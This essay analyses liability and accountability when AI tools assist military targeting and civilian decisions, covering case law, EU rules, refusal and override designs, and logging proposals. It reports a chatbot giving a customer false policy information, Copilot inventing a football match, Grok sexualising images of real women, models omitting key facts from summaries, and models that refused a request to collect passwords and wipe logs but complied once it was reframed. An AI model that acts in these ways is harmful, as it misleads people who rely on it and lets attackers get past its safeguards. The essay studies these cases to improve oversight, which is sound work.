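The Vincennes case is also a discouraging precedent for suing a military AI company. Relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. The judges reasoned that in combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, and that allowing a suit against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly. Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when the contractor was at fault.

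Contractors have another defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect under state law if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
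3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

These conditions fit a helicopter hatch, which an engineer can draw, better than a language model, because nobody can specify in advance every answer a model should give. Palantir might show that the Pentagon had approved a particular screen layout. A developer would have more trouble proving that the Pentagon had approved a model's tendency to leave facts out of summaries, because nobody designed that tendency.

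Suppose a contract did require "minimal refusal rates", as in the disputed OpenAI clause, and the model then helped with something it should have refused. The developer could argue that the government had asked for exactly this, but "minimal" is hardly a precise specification without a number or a list of requests. The developer would be much safer if the Pentagon had approved a list of test questions and the answers it wanted.

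The third condition gives a developer a reason to be frank about its model's flaws. Anthropic warned the Pentagon in writing that its models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That warning would help Anthropic if the Pentagon used them that way anyway. A company that knew its model often dropped dates from intelligence summaries but didn't say so could lose the defence.

A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, also lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks if insurance is unavailable or too expensive. Taxpayers then pay for the losses instead of the company. Victims could benefit because the money is certain to be there, but they would have to win their case first.

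The Minab families would have little basis for suing Anthropic, since no published evidence shows that Claude handled the school's record. Criminal liability is even less likely, because Anthropic's employees would at least have to know they were helping with a crime.

### When nobody has done anything unlawful

Suppose planners check a site properly using day-old images, but a clinic moves in overnight. The strike kills patients, but the planners' belief about the site was reasonable, so on the American view there is no violation. The state therefore owes no reparations, and nobody has committed a war crime because nobody acted with intent or recklessness. The contractor is protected from liability because the strike happened in combat.

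The law professor Rebecca Crootof has argued that existing rules do not cover accidents like this. International criminal law deals with people who do terrible things deliberately or, on some readings, recklessly, and the law of state responsibility deals with states that break their obligations. Neither applies to harm that is unintended and lawful, no matter how many civilians die. Crootof regards this as an old gap in the law of war that AI makes more important, because AI can cause accidents that no one foresaw.

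In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not it was unlawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and some torts require no fault. A company that uses explosives to demolish a building, for example, may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution. She would treat war similarly. Criminal courts could still try war criminals, but a victim's family wouldn't have to prove a crime to be compensated.

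The United States sometimes makes what it calls *ex gratia* condolence payments, given as a favour without admitting wrongdoing. After Kunduz it offered about $6,000 for each person killed. Crootof's scheme would make payment a legal obligation. Because each error would cost money, commanders would also have a reason to count civilian deaths and find out how often their software is wrong.

The states that fight most wars would have to agree to Crootof's proposal, which is its obvious weakness. A rich country might also come to see the payments as a price for killing civilians. But the proposal wouldn't replace punishment, and a country that pays nothing has even less reason to be careful.

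Minab probably isn't an accident in her narrow sense, because the planners seem to have broken the duty of precaution. Under her scheme, the families could claim without waiting for anyone to settle whether they did, or for the Pentagon to publish its inquiry.

### The model as an excuse in civilian life

Civilian victims can usually go to a court or regulator, and those bodies have rarely accepted organisations' attempts to blame their software. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

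Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and owed Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since Moffatt had no grounds to think that one part of the airline's site was less reliable than another.

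In Britain, West Midlands Police tried to blame a model in January 2026. The force had supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match in Birmingham, and its evidence included an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that his officers hadn't used AI. He then wrote to tell them that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

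The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, still announced that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days. The police inspectorate found that the invented match was one of several errors, and that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. No court held Guildford liable, so this was political accountability, but it followed the same principle, that an officer who puts a model's claim in an official report is responsible for it.

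The Grok case concerned a maker whose model did what users asked, whereas Air Canada and the police had used a model carelessly. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less, and it often did. Musk put the responsibility on the users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

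Regulators still took action against the companies. On 12 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X had announced in mid-January that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

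An investigation isn't a finding of liability. Ofcom was also examining X as a platform, because the Act didn't fully cover what a stand-alone chatbot generates. But this is the clearest case of a model's permissiveness causing trouble for its maker. Users typed the requests, but only the company could make Grok refuse them for everyone, and it did so within weeks of governments becoming involved.

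### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a software maker. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers long argued about whether software counted as a product under the previous rules, which date from 1985. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server.

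A maker is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. This could be close to impossible with a neural network, so the directive makes proof somewhat easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

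The maker also remains responsible after the sale for updates under its control, which matters for language models because developers retrain them so often. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original maker's control, can become liable as the manufacturer. A company that retrained a published model, as EdgeRunner did with one of OpenAI's, and sold the result in Europe might therefore be liable for it. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. That exemption could protect a hobbyist who gives away an uncensored model, but not a company that builds it into a paid product.

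The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Moffatt couldn't have used it, because he lost only money. A woman who suffered a diagnosed illness after someone used a model to make sexualised images of her might be able to use it, though she would have to persuade a court that the model was defective.

The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and users, which regulators enforce with fines, and it doesn't give victims compensation. It also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act wouldn't cover a targeting assistant that a European army used only for military work, but it would apply if the police later used the same assistant to pick suspects. The lawmakers left military use to international law, so a European family bombed by mistake would face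 most of the same gaps as one in Minab.

### Whether refusal rates and usage policies move liability

A usage policy mostly governs the relationship between the maker and the user. If a customer breaks it, the maker can close the account or perhaps recover its losses, but the people harmed by the model never agreed to the policy. Under the new EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. xAI's rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people when Grok was producing such images, but the ban did little to satisfy regulators.

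A policy can still be useful evidence. If a company forbids a use, warns about it and tries to prevent it, a court may decide that the user did something the company couldn't reasonably have expected. But if the company knew that people ignored the ban, that would be evidence that it had foreseen the harm.

The legal effect of a low refusal rate depends partly on who the model is for and how it is likely to be used. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider its foreseeable use and intended users. A model that explains how to build a roadside bomb might be defective if a company offers it to the public, but not if the company sells it only to bomb-disposal teams. So a maker takes on more legal risk by relaxing refusals for everybody than by relaxing them only for customers it has checked.

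In military sales, some of the risk moves to the buyer. If a government asks for fewer refusals, approves the tests and receives honest warnings, it has made the decision itself, and the contractor has a stronger defence under *Boyle*. That defence is weaker if the company removes the refusals on its own initiative and advertises the model as safe for targeting.

If an officer goes ahead after a model refuses or gives a specific warning, a prosecutor could use that response as evidence that he knew of the risk. If the Pentagon has bought a model that never refuses or warns, he can more plausibly claim that he didn't know. A prosecutor might then have to build a case against whoever chose the model, and prove that this person knew what officers would no longer be told.

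## Refusal policies, overrides and records of who decided

A prosecutor can't show that an officer ignored a warning unless there is a record of it. The US military has had trouble answering even the simpler question of whether AI helped choose a particular target.

### Central Command and the 2024 strikes

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked Iranian-backed militias and allied forces in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. She was describing Maven's image recognition, not a language model.

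One of the missiles hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. Two years after the strike, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, then said, "We have no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described.

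If the second answer is true, the first is weak evidence, because "no indication" may only mean that nobody looked. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm reviews and found that none had examined the technology used in choosing targets.

In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the law professor Jessica Dorsey concluded that the military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments. That is a natural reading of a military spokesperson's statement, but the spokesperson was speaking for the task force in Iraq, and another office may have the record. The statement also concerned one strike, but the companion article, *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), makes it sound as if Central Command didn't know whether AI had played a part in any strike.

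The Pentagon's mapping agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The family could get an answer to its question from such a label only if staff copied it into the strike file.

### What a refusal can do for accountability

Suppose an officer asks a model to rank twelve sites, and this time the model can read an analyst's remark from last year that site 7 might have become a clinic.

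If the model refuses to rank site 7, that may stop the strike, but only if the officer has no other way to continue. In Maven he could probably pick the site from the map himself. The refusal could also leave a record if the system stores it with the time and the officer's name.

The wording of a refusal affects how much it proves about what the officer knew. If the model wrote only "I can't help with that", he could honestly say he took it for another false refusal. He would have much more trouble explaining why he ignored a reply that quoted the analyst's remark.

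A refusal alone doesn't force anyone to take responsibility for going ahead. The officer could ask a colleague to rank the sites by hand, and the file might never show that anyone had overruled the refusal. To prevent this, the targeting software would have to hold site 7 until an authorised person recorded a decision to proceed, known as an override.

### Silence and hidden filters

Refusals can also make it less clear who decided. If a model answers everything, its answer gives the officer no reason to think a request is lawful. Once it refuses some requests, an answer starts to look like approval. An officer who sees a warning about site 7 may assume that the model has checked the other eleven sites and found nothing wrong, when it may have had no information about them.

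If a model nearly always refuses to help kill shipwrecked survivors, an answer from it is some evidence that it wasn't asked to do that, because the request itself would reveal the crime. But when a site's record is old, the lack of a refusal is no evidence that attacking the site is lawful. An officer could still say in his defence that the model refuses unlawful requests and didn't refuse this one. The software could weaken that excuse by showing what it had checked, for instance with "no information on current use" beside each of the other eleven sites.

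A vendor's hidden filter causes a different problem, because it involves someone the officer can't see in the decision. Suppose a filter outside the model removes anything that looks medical, and the officer gets a ranking of eleven sites that omits site 7 without explanation. If site 7 is a clinic, the filter has done some good. But if it is a missile battery the enemy has labelled as a clinic, and it later fires on American troops, then an engineer spared it rather than a commander, perhaps by adjusting the filter a week earlier without knowing the site existed.

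The blank replies in EdgeRunner's tests were a mild form of this. A filter should notify the user when it removes something, and the log should include the filter's version. An investigator could then at least find out whose rule changed the answer.

### One request through four designs

The developer and the military could handle the request about the twelve sites in four ways.

The model could rank all twelve sites, with site 7 third, and not mention the analyst's remark. The officer would then approve the list in good faith. If patients died, he could say that the model had the remark and left it out, and the developer could say that a person approved the target.

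The model could rank all twelve sites but quote the remark beside site 7. The officer still decides, and he can do so immediately. The log should show whether he opened the warning, because an unopened warning proves very little about what he knew.

The system could rank the other eleven sites and hold site 7. Staff could send site 7 back for new images, or a named officer of sufficient rank could release it after writing down a reason. The hold has to be built into the targeting software because a language model can withhold only its own answer.

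The model could also refuse the whole request. The officer would then lose its help with eleven lawful targets as well as the doubtful one. He may take the list to another model that can't read the analyst's remark, in which case the refusal would have made things worse.

| Design | Who decides | What a log could show | Cost in time | Who could later blame the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | The officer, unaware of the remark | The request and the ranking | None | The officer, with good reason |
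| Answer with a warning | The officer, aware of the remark if he reads it | The warning, and whether he opened it | Seconds to read, longer to check | The officer, but only if most sites carry warnings |
| Hold for an override | A named senior officer | The doubt, the name and the reason | Minutes to a day, for one site | Hardly anyone, if the hold states the doubt |
| Refuse outright | The model, or whoever works around it | The refusal, but perhaps nothing after it | A new start on all twelve sites | Commanders, for the delay |

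The hold does the most for accountability in this case. It also meets the Pentagon's main objection to vendor-set limits, because an officer can still proceed without calling the vendor. But it takes up a senior officer's time, so it only works if the system holds few sites. A warning is better for common, minor doubts, such as a record that is a few months old.

A model that recognises the order to kill the men in the water should refuse it, with no option to override. No officer has the authority to approve such an order, and a signature would only help identify the culprit after the men were dead.

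### Irregular's rules for refusing

Someone has to specify which requests belong in which design. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for computer security in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Irregular, an AI security company. They found that three leading models refused a request to collect files that might contain passwords and to wipe the access logs, then complied with the same request when it had a different introduction.

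They therefore ignore what users say about their purpose, which should also help with models that refuse more when users say they are authorised. They rate the content of each request on five scales:

1. how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
2. how much harm that attack could do;
3. how much expertise the answer supplies;
4. how much the answer would help a defender;
5. how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

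Each organisation then chooses its own thresholds. In the strictest example in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the model answers only if the possible harm is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate. The paper acknowledges that this would probably block many useful requests, and it also gives more permissive examples.

Accountability depends on having a person who chooses the thresholds and can later be asked to defend them. Under a contract that demands "minimal refusal rates", an investigator has no comparable decision to examine. The Pentagon could write and sign its own thresholds and require the developer to follow them.

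Linder and colleagues don't discuss targeting, and their method would need changes to cover it. A list of coordinates doesn't show that one of them is a clinic, so the system would also have to rate the records behind the list, including their age and any conflicting remarks. A user could also split one job into many harmless-looking requests, asking first about distances, then about fuel, then about weapons. The researchers acknowledge that rating requests one at a time misses this. Experts also did the rating by hand, and they sometimes disagreed.

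### Proposals for approval and logging

*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Naomi Solomon, contains the most detailed proposal for recording military use. She would bar language models from nominating or ranking targets on their own and require a designated official to approve such outputs before anyone uses them. For crises and strategic planning, the official would have to be at least a lieutenant colonel, navy commander or civilian equivalent, and would enter the prompt, the output and a short justification in a decision log. A new oversight committee would record every model output, with the time and the supervisor's name, in a central, encrypted log kept for at least five years.

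This would be a large improvement on "no way of knowing". But if the model ranked the twelve sites without comment, the decision log would contain only the request, the ranking, and perhaps a sentence about the commander's priorities, with no mention of a clinic. An investigator would also need the documents the model read, its version, and any warnings or filters that someone had switched off. Five years may also be too short a time to keep the log. An analyst noted in 2019 that the Minab building seemed to be a school, and under a five-year rule a log entry from that year could have been deleted before the strike in 2026.

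Solomon also wants whoever approves a recommendation to bear legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome. That is fair if the approver has seen the doubts about the recommendation and has time to look into them. Otherwise, the rule would create by law what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, with a lieutenant colonel held responsible for a summary that left out the important part.

Official guidance is less specific about individual decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires staff to label any product made with AI's help. It also requires the department to state who is accountable for each agreed use of a system. Under the directive, a relevant expert should check the output when AI supports a risky decision. Its main text doesn't require a log of each use in targeting. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Defence* (Pollard,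 2025), confirmed that the directive was still the ministry's principal framework for AI and also covered systems bought from outside.

The International Committee of the Red Cross concentrates on how officers use the software. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommends screens that show how current the underlying data is and let users challenge an output. The committee asks armed forces to consider deliberately slowing down at certain points, which it calls "tactical patience". It also wants them to review afterwards how users responded to the software, and to suspend systems that prove unreliable. The recommendations do not explicitly require logs, though a reviewer could hardly reconstruct an officer's response without them.

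NATO doesn't seem to have published a rule on logging AI in targeting, though it lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles for using AI. NATO (2023) promised a certification standard by the end of that year to turn these principles into concrete checks, but the British directive described the standard as still in development in November 2024.

A wider group of countries endorsed audit trails at the February 2026 REAIM summit, an international meeting on military AI. The summit's non-binding text also recommends digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, according to Dawn. Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit* reports that the United States and China declined to join.

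American legislators have drafted firmer requirements. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would require the Pentagon to write rules on approval, human involvement and "auditability" for AI that materially influences the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change", because the present directive is about autonomous weapons. The House draft would let the Pentagon decide what an auditable system must record, while the Senate committee's draft specifies the data and logic behind target selection.

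### Overrides that become routine

An override works as a check only if the officer thinks about it. Suppose a lieutenant colonel spends a 12-hour shift on nothing but held targets. She has 72 minutes for each if there are 10, but only 108 seconds if there are 400, which is barely enough to read the file.

People have approved targets even faster than that. According to *The Independent*, an Israeli intelligence officer told *The Guardian* that he spent about 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A log of his work would still have shown a human approval for each target.

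A log could reveal this kind of approval if it recorded how long each file was open and what the officer wrote. An auditor who found the same sentence under 400 releases would have reason to investigate. The share of holds that an officer releases is harder to interpret, because a careful officer will release nearly all of them if nearly all are false alarms. Auditors could test an officer during exercises by placing a few records with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the officer catches.

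Warnings and holds may also make commanders uncomfortable because they create evidence. A commander who expects an investigation might prefer software that never flags a clinic. So the log should record who set the threshold for warnings and who raised it or turned warnings off. Otherwise, the officer using the system could truthfully say he saw no warning, and investigators would not know whom to question next.

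### Records that nobody publishes

Logs of real strikes would be classified, with good reason, because they would show what the military knew and how it found out. A central log of every prompt and answer would also be very valuable to foreign spies, which is an argument for keeping separate logs in a common format.

Secret logs can still be useful. Military investigators, courts-martial and cleared congressional staff could read them, and a commander might behave differently knowing this. But the institution that keeps the logs also has the most to lose from them. Solomon's oversight committee would have the power to make unannounced inspections, suspend systems and publish reports, but it would sit under the Pentagon, whose existing council on responsible AI went months without meeting. An inspector outside the department, with a protected copy of the logs, would be harder to ignore.

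Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for traceability in military AI and transparency about its uses and effects. The military could meet the first demand without meeting the second. It could know which officer released site 7, and why, while the patients' families got a letter of condolence with no explanation.

The Pentagon could publish some of this without revealing a target or a source. It could report each year how many targets its software held, how many of them officers released, and how many of the released sites turned out to be civilian. Once it had admitted responsibility for a death, it could also tell the family whether AI had contributed to the strike. In al-Rawi's case, the military had already confirmed the strike and the victim's name, and its technology chief had spoken publicly about using AI that night, so it's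 hard to see what secret a proper answer would have revealed.
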